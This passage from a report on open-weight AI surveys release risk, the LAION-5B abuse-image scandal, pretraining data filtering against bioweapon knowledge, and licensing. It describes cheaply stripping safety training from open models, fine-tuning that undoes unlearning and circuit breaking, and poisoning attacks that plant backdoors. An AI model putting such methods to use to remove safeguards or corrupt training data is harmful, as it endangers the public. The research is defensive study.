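
The OSI judged that EleutherAI's Pythia met its definition, but Pythia would fail a rule that required openly licensed data, because it was trained on the Pile, which includes pirated books. EleutherAI's Comma models, trained on the Common Pile, would pass. BLOOM fell short of the OSI's definition because its licence restricts use.

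Meta, by contrast, considered the OSI's definition too strict and kept calling its Llama models open source although they did not meet it. Mozilla's review of open releases showed that most developers release less than even this compromise definition requires.

The critics have the better argument if the aim is to reproduce a model or study how data affects it. The OSI's rule makes more sense for a legal label that must also cover medical models. Neither version covers safety, so a model can meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

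### Released weights and marginal risk

The main objection to open release is that nobody can reverse it. When a company finds people misusing a model on its own servers, it can block them, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep copies, run them where nobody can monitor them, and remove the safeguards through further training. In 2023 researchers stripped most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest commentary, applies the objection to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match human experts at most tasks. It warns that any guardrails on such a system would be "as good as gone" after a wide release.

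Defenders of open models reply that what matters is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes whatever people can already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open models. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2019 between the full GPT-2 and the version that was already public.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure. An assessor names a specific threat, asks how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of additional harm, considers how easily society could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images of real people but low for automated searches for software flaws,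 at a time when models were much worse at hacking.

Lambert describes their paper as showing that language models raised documented risks only very slightly. Their own conclusion was more cautious, because they found that existing research was too weak to establish the marginal risk for several threats, including biological weapons. Bommasani discussed the question with Tech Brew (2024) after he and others published another paper on it in *Science*. Better evidence would help both sides, since critics often describe what a model could do without checking what people can already do.

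Even a good estimate of marginal risk can mislead if the baseline rises with each release. In a hypothetical example, online fraud costs a country $100 million a year, and a new open model would raise that by 3%. The developer reasonably calls the increase small and publishes. If 20 developers do this in turn, each comparing its model with those already available, annual losses reach about $181 million (100 × 1.03^20). No single release looks dangerous, and even the last developer can truthfully say that criminals already have something almost as good. To avoid this, a regulator would also have to compare each release with a fixed starting point.

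EleutherAI now works on safeguards that survive further training, partly by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Such safeguards would weaken the objection that users can remove an open model's protections, but they would not let a developer recall a model after release.

### The American debate in 2026

The argument reached Washington as open-weight models approached the performance of the best commercial ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched leading American models on some tests. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that the open approach risked making AI "ungovernable". Ball was also surprised that China allowed the release of such good models. But he said he might accept open weights at "this level of marginal risk", so he shared the defenders' way of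 measuring risk and was mainly worried about where the trend would lead. OpenAI also competes with free models, so it has a commercial reason to want limits on them.

Lambert, who has helped build open models, argued against a ban. In June he and the writer Kevin Xu had defended open models for their benefits to education, innovation and competition. In July he warned that vague federal oversight could lead to a clash over the most capable open models, or a ban on them. He also recommends, in his reading list, an article by Florian Brand, who points out that people regularly get round the guardrails of closed models and have caused real harm that way. This undercuts any claim that closed models are safe, but companies still have more control over closed models because they can fix them after an attack.

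A dispute over a bill in August concerned the discretion it would give a regulator. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz described an early critic who accepted that the bill would not "kill open source" as written, but called it awful because a regulator could later change its thresholds. Mowshowitz expected the same argument to go on forever. He thought it fair to ask what a hostile White House could do to open developers or a major lab with such powers.

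By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and a major American lab had resumed releasing open weights. The emphasis of the case for openness had also changed. EleutherAI had put safety research first in 2021, whereas in September the OSI backed a call for more American open models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), citing competition, local control and lower costs. Critics still objected over safeguards, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* brought that objection to a general audience in the autumn.

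Leahy's 2021 argument assumed the released model would be well behind the frontier. GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model EleutherAI released, had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by only a few months, so its makers can't rely on the same argument. The models Ai2 and EleutherAI publish today are still far weaker than the best commercial ones. A rule aimed at the most capable systems would not cover them unless a regulator later lowered the threshold.

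## Safety checks before release and the failure of LAION-5B

Most of the argument over open release was about what people could do with a finished model. Datasets raise a different problem because web crawls collect illegal and private material. LAION checked its image datasets before publishing them, but later had to withdraw them because the checks had missed images of child sexual abuse.

### Datasheets and ethics boards

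Volunteer groups that released large datasets in 2021 and 2022 relied mainly on automated filters and documentation. The documentation was usually a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and proper uses. Some academic conferences also reviewed the ethics of the papers presenting the data.

The datasheet published with the paper *LAION-5B* has 59 questions, many of them answered frankly. LAION acknowledged that the dataset contained sensitive content and that nobody had notified the people in the pictures. It warned against putting any model trained on the unfiltered data into production, calling this "neither safe nor responsible". But the warning was not binding, because LAION released its list of links and captions under a licence that allows commercial use.

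When asked about ethical review, LAION named two outside bodies and no board of its own. The University of Washington's human subjects office had told the team that its work needed no review, because the data was public and the researchers did not intervene with the people depicted. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, found no serious ethical issues, but they were assessing a paper for a conference at the end of 2022, months after LAION had put the dataset online in March.

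The university's answer was common. American rules on human subjects mainly cover research in which scientists interact with people or obtain identifiable private information about them. Review boards often decide that scraping public web pages does neither. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, got the same answer when they searched a similar dataset for passports and other personal documents.

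Material on a public page may still be private. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed. A LAION contributor replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since LAION did not host them.

### LAION's filters

LAION did try to remove illegal images. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, describes the filters for its first large release, LAION-400M. They relied on CLIP, the OpenAI model that LAION also used to match pictures with captions:

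1. CLIP compared each image with a list of categories, some of them sexual. If the two closest categories were both sexual, the software tagged the image "NSFW" (not safe for work). If only one was, it used the tag "UNSURE", and otherwise "UNLIKELY".
2. The software dropped images tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if their captions contained words related to children or teenagers.
3. It compared images with categories related to children and dropped those that matched.
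4. It repeated the keyword check with words related to animals.

Other sexual images stayed in the dataset with their tags, so that users could remove them.

LAION's volunteers then checked 3,456 entries by hand. Twelve were sexual, and the software had missed eight of them. It had also wrongly tagged 73 harmless images. Schuhmann concluded that sexual content was rare enough, at under 1%, "to make this not an issue". But eight misses in 3,456 entries would mean nearly a million untagged sexual images among the dataset's 414 million, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

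For LAION-5B, the volunteers trained a better classifier that scored how likely each image was to be unsafe. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the dataset's announcement, reports 96% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images. The classifier marked about 3% of the dataset as unsafe. LAION kept these entries, partly so that safety researchers could study them. Beaumont warned that harmful pictures might remain among the entries marked safe.

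LAION's leaders also knew that abuse images might have got through. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a researcher asked on LAION's Discord server in 2021 about illegal material. Richard Vencu, the lead engineer, replied that the group had tried to remove it but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

### The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

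Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published the first outside audit, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), within weeks of LAION-400M's release. They typed ordinary words into the dataset's public search page. Words for women, such as "aunty" or "Latina", brought up pornography, and some of the images showed rape.

The search software might have been partly to blame, so they also examined the dataset's files directly. They took every entry whose caption contained a given word and counted those with a sexual term in the caption or web address. The last column of this table shows how many of those entries LAION had tagged as NSFW.

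| Word in caption | Entries | With a sexual term | Tagged "NSFW" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

The method was crude. Its list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", so it would have counted an advertisement for an adult-size nun costume. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain so large a gap between the last two columns, so LAION's tags were missing a great deal.

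Birhane and colleagues also showed that CLIP could favour offensive captions. When they tested it on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, below LAION's threshold of 0.3, while one that called her a "smiling housewife" scored 0.31. If the crawler had found both captions, LAION would have kept only the second. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurred.

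Birhane and colleagues objected more broadly that cleaning a dataset takes far more money and work than collecting it. LAION estimated that collecting another billion image-text pairs would cost $5,000. The creators of ImageNet, an older image collection, were still struggling to clean fewer than 15 million pictures a decade after its release. Birhane and colleagues asked whether anyone should publish a dataset they cannot clean, but they recognized that prohibiting this might leave large datasets to big companies.

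Birhane and colleagues recommended a licence limited to non-commercial research, which would let outsiders keep studying the problem. They did not ask LAION to withdraw the data. Other researchers had found that withdrawn datasets kept circulating on file-sharing sites and that scientists continued to use them in hundreds of papers.

LAION followed part of this advice. *LAION-5B* credits the audit with prompting the dataset's better tags and recommends "academic use-only" in bold type. But LAION kept the permissive licence and made the new dataset 14 times as large as the old one.

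### Thiel's investigation

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on online harms, began examining LAION-5B in September 2023. The AI researcher Alex Champandard had alerted him to an entry whose caption appeared to describe child abuse. Champandard also noticed that a user had reported a similar entry in August 2022 and that a LAION engineer had removed it seven months later.

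American law makes it a crime to search for or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so Thiel (2023) needed a way to find it without looking at it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, he combined several methods. Microsoft's PhotoDNA compared fingerprints, short codes computed from images, with those of known abuse images, and could recognize a picture even after small changes. Exact fingerprints from an American child-protection centre matched only identical files. Thiel also used a classifier that could flag abuse images not yet on any list, and searched for pictures similar to confirmed ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the results where it could.

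Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. That is roughly one suspected item per 1.8 million entries. A hand check of 3,456 random entries, like the one LAION did in 2021, would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of including at least one.

The true number was probably higher. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the study covered about 32 million entries, half a percent of the dataset. Thiel had started with the entries most likely to be illegal, so multiplying his count by 200 to cover the whole dataset would greatly overstate the total. But the lists of known images are incomplete, and about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, though some of those pictures may have been online when developers downloaded images for training. Thiel guessed in an interview that the full number was two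 to five times what he had found (Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, 2023).

Thiel acknowledged that LAION had made an effort, and its safety scores had helped his search. But he said a child-protection organization could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image during data collection. LAION had instead written its own list of keywords. The list included legal terms such as "underaged", which people who post abuse images avoid and which mean little to an image model.

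Researchers had thought that image generators produced abuse material by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Thiel's report concluded that real abuse images in the training data probably also had some influence, especially those that appeared many times, but it did not measure how much.

### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) defended its filters as "rigorous" and called the withdrawal temporary. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist and that Stanford should have warned it much earlier. Security researchers usually give an organization time to fix a fault before publishing it, but LAION had taken seven months to deal with the user's report in 2022.

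Repairing the dataset was difficult because many people had the original. If LAION had deleted only the illegal entries, anyone with the original could have compared the two versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had begun the study hoping to remove the abuse images from the LAION datasets, but when Stanford published it, he told 404 Media that the datasets probably needed to be scrapped.

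*Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes how LAION solved this problem when it repaired the dataset. LAION obtained about 16.2 million fingerprints of images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, and another 3,114 from Thiel. It could compare the lists without opening any pictures because it had already computed exact fingerprints for its own entries in early 2023, to stop people from slipping false images into the dataset.

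This comparison led LAION to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The matches it reports for each source (1,129 from the Canadian centre, 18 from the British charity and 1,714 from Thiel) add up to more than that, 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION also removed links to pictures, reported by Human Rights Watch, that were legal but might reveal private information about children.

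LAION hid these deletions among millions of others. It released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024 in two versions:

- For the research version, it removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption.
- For the "research-safe" version, it removed about 176 million entries, including most of the remaining sexual images.

LAION called 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images and said the figure refuted claims of "many thousands". It is a reasonable upper bound for working links to the listed images, since many of the links were probably dead. The total could be higher, because exact fingerprints miss resized or re-saved copies and images that no organization has listed. Thiel had identified 3,226 suspected items in a small part of the dataset.

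The repair still improved the dataset. Thiel had asked for whole categories of material to be removed, not just the known links, and the safer version came close to that. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to terms before downloading either version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, builds on the repaired data.

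### Copies and models already in use

LAION could not recall the copies that others had downloaded. It urged people to delete them or clean them using the new version, but it had no way to check whether anyone did.

Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models." He estimated that people had built thousands of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in 2022. The training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had included both sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. Thiel described at least five recent cases in which people appeared to have used such models to make sexual images of real schoolchildren.

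Stability AI said it trained its own models on filtered data and blocked unsafe prompts and outputs on its service. Neither step affects a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on someone's computer. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre said in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). Almost a year later, a case study by the child-safety organization Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular in offenders' dark-web communities for making abuse images.

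O'Brien and Hadero report that Google, by contrast, decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, an image generator trained partly on LAION-400M, after an audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google told 404 Media that only this first research model had used LAION's data. Because nobody outside Google had the weights, the company could drop the data and train a new version.

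Withholding Imagen was easier for Google than withholding a dataset would have been for LAION, because Google could learn from the model without releasing it, whereas LAION existed to publish data. Google's decision also prevented outsiders from examining the model. But the audit findings Google acted on were much like those Birhane and colleagues had published in 2021, so the developers who released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 had a similar warning.

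### Whether openness helped

LAION argued that the episode supported open datasets, because anyone can inspect them and help correct mistakes. Thiel agreed that he could do the study only because LAION had disclosed its data. He suspected that closed models had similar problems to varying degrees, though his team had scanned only LAION's dataset (Fortune, 2023). He wanted the training data of closed models to be open to audit too.

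Thiel nevertheless told O'Brien and Hadero that such a dataset should have stayed within a research operation, "if anything", and that nobody should have released it "without a lot more rigorous attention". Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, had told them earlier that year that AI would be safer and fairer if the whole public could benefit from the data.

LAION is right that an open dataset is easier to check than a secret one, but this argument works poorly for abuse images because most people cannot legally search for them. It took almost 21 months from LAION-5B's release, and help from several specialist organizations, to establish that the dataset included such images. Those organizations could have done the same work before thousands of models depended on the dataset if LAION had shared it only with approved researchers. LAION now restricts access to Re-LAION-5B and advises anyone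 who builds a dataset from the web to filter it with fingerprint lists from child-protection bodies.

### Audits and release rules in 2025 and 2026

Fingerprint lists don't help find personal documents such as passports, because nobody keeps a complete list of leaked ones. Hong and colleagues looked for such documents in CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Researchers had released it in April 2023 for DataComp, a competition to build better training datasets. By the time of their audit, people had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times.

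CommonPool's makers had taken more precautions than LAION. They filtered out sexual images and offensive text, and their download program blurred faces by default. They also warned in the datasheet that the collection very probably contained sensitive data.

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool in April 2025. They used software to flag possible personal information, then checked the flagged items by hand because many were false alarms. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, some belonging to children. Each document in the sample suggests roughly a thousand in the full dataset, though an estimate from one or two finds is very uncertain. The researchers estimated that there were at least 136,000 résumés, counting only those of people they could also find online.

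By one estimate, CommonPool's face blurring missed at least 100 million faces. Its makers had chosen a free face detector even though a commercial one did better in their comparison. Users could also turn off the blurring, and the dataset lists the position of every detected face, which makes faces easier to extract. As with LAION-5B, the makers intended the data for research but chose a licence that allows commercial use.

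The suppliers' published rules and checks cover different things. LAION sets rules on who may download Re-LAION-5B and strongly advises against industrial use, although the licence permits it. In a 2021 post on releasing language models, EleutherAI ruled out publishing one of unprecedented size. For the Common Pile in 2025, the team mainly checked whether the text was openly licensed, which is little help in judging whether it is private or dangerous. Ai2 published safety scores with its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Users could see that the largest model's average fell slightly during post-training, but publishing the scores did not commit Ai2 to a minimum score for release.

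## Changing a model's safety through its training data

Removing material from a training corpus can protect the people it describes and also changes what a model can do. A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, so if the corpus contains little about a dangerous subject, the model learns little about that subject. This limit is in place before developers train the model to refuse requests or add a filter to its answers.

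Safeguards added after pretraining leave the knowledge in place. Post-training can teach a model to decline a harmful request, but Maini, Goyal and colleagues warn in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Rathi and Radford report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that someone who wants the knowledge back can defeat current unlearning methods with just a few steps of further training. Anyone can do such training on an open-weight model.

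A corpus maker's choices therefore affect every developer who uses the corpus unchanged. Most developers in Baack's study of Common Crawl used a version that someone else had filtered. If the makers of such a version had removed text about hazardous biology, every model trained on it would have contained less information about that subject.

### The filter in "Deep Ignorance"

In August 2025 EleutherAI published a test of this idea with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and researchers at Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. EleutherAI chose this subject because biological weapons are a commonly cited threat and because unlearning researchers already had a relevant benchmark, the biology part of WMDP. The benchmark's questions cover background knowledge that is harmless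 in itself, so the study measures a stand-in for dangerous ability.

The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words from a list, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the words pass without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

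A hospital's page on hand-washing, for example, might contain two listed words, but the classifier should label it harmless and let it through. The word search comes first because it takes so little computation. The classifier needed only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The second stage is optional. Without it, the filter removes every document that contains two listed words, including the page on hand-washing.

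### The models and the comparison groups

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design as EleutherAI's Pythia. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist text.

| Model | Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Documents removed (main, final) |
|---|---|---|---|
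| Unfiltered | None | None | None |
| Strong filter | Word list only | Word list only | 8.42%, 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Word list only | Word list and classifier | 8.42%, 4.96% |

For both filtered models, the team used only the word list to filter the main stage's data, so the simple word search contributed more to the results than the classifier did. The team preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. It repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

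The team also applied a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text while trying to preserve the rest. A second version also trained the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its internal processing. Earlier work had found that circuit breaking survived tampering better than other methods, which made it a demanding comparison.

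Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP questions, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options together and instead scores each option by the probability the model assigns to it.

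On this second version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge further. The team tested unrelated knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading with EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness and saw no loss from filtering. They acknowledged that removing so much text might have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

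### How long the effect lasted

Filtering did best when the team tried to undo its own safeguards by training the models further on documents about the filtered subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards withstood.

Even harmless training soon made circuit breaking ineffective. The team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text to imitate the way companies often adapt an open model by training it on their own documents. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subject.

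The filtered models still withstood only a modest amount of training, about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to get, and point out that WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That cost might stop a lone criminal, but a government could afford it. Anyone who restored the knowledge to an open-weight model could also post the altered copy for others to use.

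The models were also small and not very capable. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related science, and experiments at this size cannot rule that out.

Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning specific facts, but not from behaving badly. Two earlier studies removed toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models from one of these studies, by Maini and colleagues, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to tampering. O'Brien's team suggests that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request can develop without any particular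 text. If so, organizations that build training datasets can do more to limit a model's knowledge of weapons than to prevent it from deceiving people.

Other researchers try to influence behaviour by changing the data in different ways, such as rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared starting such measures at the beginning of pretraining, a fifth of the way through and three fifths of the way through. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's published post-training data, then tested fixes.

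### Information supplied in a prompt

The main limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned in training. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself.

| Test | Circuit breaking alone | Filtering alone |
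|---|---|---|
| Further training on ordinary text | Soon fails | Holds |
| Further training on the filtered subject | Fails early | Substantial resistance |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Holds | Fails |
| Training on the subject, then the passage | Fails | Fails |

The two methods have different weaknesses, so using both gave the best protection overall. But no model withstood further training combined with a helpful passage.

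O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if it only repeats what a search engine found, because the user could read the same page. This is less reassuring for a capable model, which could explain a difficult paper or combine several. However, a company that keeps its weights private could make use of the weakness by training one filtered model and giving approved biologists a database of the missing material to use with it.

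The team also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to confuse the models further. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate biology made the models better at guessing which answers sounded right.

### Adoption or parallel invention

Anthropic published similar experiments on 19 August 2025 in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data without the text that a classifier had marked as harmful. The experiments covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

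They first compared six ways of finding harmful text. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document worked best on artificial test documents but was too expensive for a whole corpus. A much smaller model trained for the task did almost as well. When they filtered the training data with the two combined, the resulting model was slightly better at answering the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. A filter's accuracy in a test is thus a poor guide to its effect on a model. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

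The small classifier did better on its own. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, because it counts only the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model did not do significantly worse on harmless tests. But the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so this is a weaker test than EleutherAI's. Chen and colleagues did not check whether further training would restore the knowledge, and recommended that others study this.

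They describe EleutherAI's study as concurrent with their own. The timing supports this, since both came out in the same month and Anthropic could hardly have compared six classifiers and trained its models in the days between. Kyle O'Brien, EleutherAI's lead researcher on the study, also treated the result as independent support in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong.

OpenAI had started filtering even earlier. It wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing a filter from GPT-4o (quoted in Fortune, 2025). GPT-4o came out in May 2024, more than a year before "Deep Ignorance", so OpenAI cannot have got the idea from that paper.

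EleutherAI contributed by publishing evidence that others could check. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the study, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything". There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic uses EleutherAI's filter, but their secrecy would hide it if they did.

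### Developments in 2026

Anthropic has since looked for a more flexible method. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a company that wants one version of a model with advanced virology and one without has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on an alternative called GRAM, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

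GRAM gives the model a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for instance, it can use its general knowledge, but only the virology group changes. Deleting that group after training removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. Each group can be kept or deleted, so one training run with four subjects produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

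In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it about as well as filtering did. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

GRAM still needs a way to label text by subject, so research on filters remains useful. But GRAM changes the training process itself, which a corpus maker does not control.

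OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that wants to make base models safer through targeted changes to pretraining and to detect unsafe behaviour during training.

EleutherAI's influence is easier to trace at Thinking Machines, a company that releases open-weight models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that curating pretraining data to reduce dangerous abilities "remains an active research question rather than an established solution". In August the company offered research grants. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks for classifiers that can find hazardous text at scale without discarding too much harmless science, and cites "Deep Ignorance" and Anthropic's study as earlier work on the problem. The nonprofit's paper has thus helped shape what research a developer will fund, though this does not mean the developer uses the filter.

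EleutherAI now also runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, according to EleutherAI's list of programmes. FAR.AI tested Thinking Machines' Inkling model for dangerous abilities before its release, so it already works with at least one developer the programme might want to reach. A FAR.AI researcher also contributed to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Little is public about the accelerator beyond its name and partners, so it is too early to count it as a way of reaching the labs.

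The developers whose adoption of filtering would matter most may be harder to reach. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. It cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Filtering may also help less with hacking than with biology, since much of the knowledge used in hacking is ordinary programming that developers want a model to have.

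### Planted documents

Changing the training data can also make a model less safe. Data poisoning means planting documents in a training set to change how a model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training corpus to poison a model, which would make larger corpora safer because the attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more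 text, as developers normally do.

The number of planted documents needed was nearly the same at every size. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so planted documents could work there while making up a far smaller share of the data. In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the proportion of planted text and where it appeared in training. They found the same pattern when they planted documents after pretraining instead of during it.

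The study removes the main reason to think that size alone would protect frontier models. It does not prove that the pattern continues at their scale, because they have far more than 13 billion parameters.

This is a problem for suppliers of web data, because a single Common Crawl release holds billions of pages, too many for anyone to read. A filter for hazardous knowledge can miss some documents and still greatly reduce what the model knows, but a filter that removes 99% of planted documents may fail if the remaining 1% are enough to poison the model. Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences.

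Outsiders can search an open corpus for planted text, but an attacker can also study the corpus and its published filters. A cautious lab therefore has good reason to check any public dataset itself, which makes it less dependent on the supplier's checks.

### Whether a public filter binds a lab

A lab that collects its own data, as OpenAI does with its crawler, can avoid the filters applied to a public corpus. A developer without a crawler can go back to Common Crawl's nearly raw pages. A lab that sells to biologists might even want to restore some of the science that a broad word list removes, and rely on its other safeguards against misuse.

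The filter has more effect on developers who take a ready-made corpus. Suppose the next version of DCLM left out hazardous biology. A start-up that trained on it would get a model with less knowledge of that subject unless it tracked down the missing text. It could switch to FineWeb, but would have little reason to if filtering does as little harm to general ability as EleutherAI found. If the filtered corpus produced worse models, developers would probably switch to another one.

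EleutherAI has also published its filtering code, so a frontier lab could run the filter on pages it had crawled itself. The filter needs so little computation that expense is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the lab would decide what to remove, and EleutherAI could not check whether the lab had removed anything.

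## Licences, opt-outs, paid access and withdrawal

A supplier that wants more say over how labs use its work can write conditions into a licence, opt out of crawling, charge for access or take its work down. Nonprofits and the publishers whose pages they collect have tried all of these, mostly to protect copyright or income rather than to make models safer.

### BLOOM's use restrictions

BigScience released BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone use, change and sell the model but bans 13 kinds of use. Among other things, users may not use the model to exploit children, spread falsehoods to harm someone, publish machine-written text without saying so, give medical advice, or predict whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a model derived from it must include the same restrictions in their own terms. The licence also covers models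 trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly.

BLOOM's licence does not cover the model's training data or anything BigScience learned while building it, so a lab could read the project's papers and adopt its methods without agreeing to any licence terms.

It is unclear who could sue over a breach of BLOOM's licence. BigScience called itself an open collaboration and never incorporated, so a claim would probably have to come from Hugging Face or other participants with rights in the model. They would have to show either that the user had accepted the licence as a contract or that copyright protects BLOOM's weights, which is unsettled because a computer sets them. Someone harmed by a forbidden use is not a party to the licence and would have to rely on ordinary law. The licensor would also have to find out about the breach, and a clinic that ran BLOOM on its own computers to interpret test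 results would leave no public trace.

Ai2 released its Dolma corpus in 2023 under a licence that restricted some uses and asked people to report on what they built. In April 2024 Ai2 replaced it with a licence that mainly requires attribution.

### How often licence terms survive

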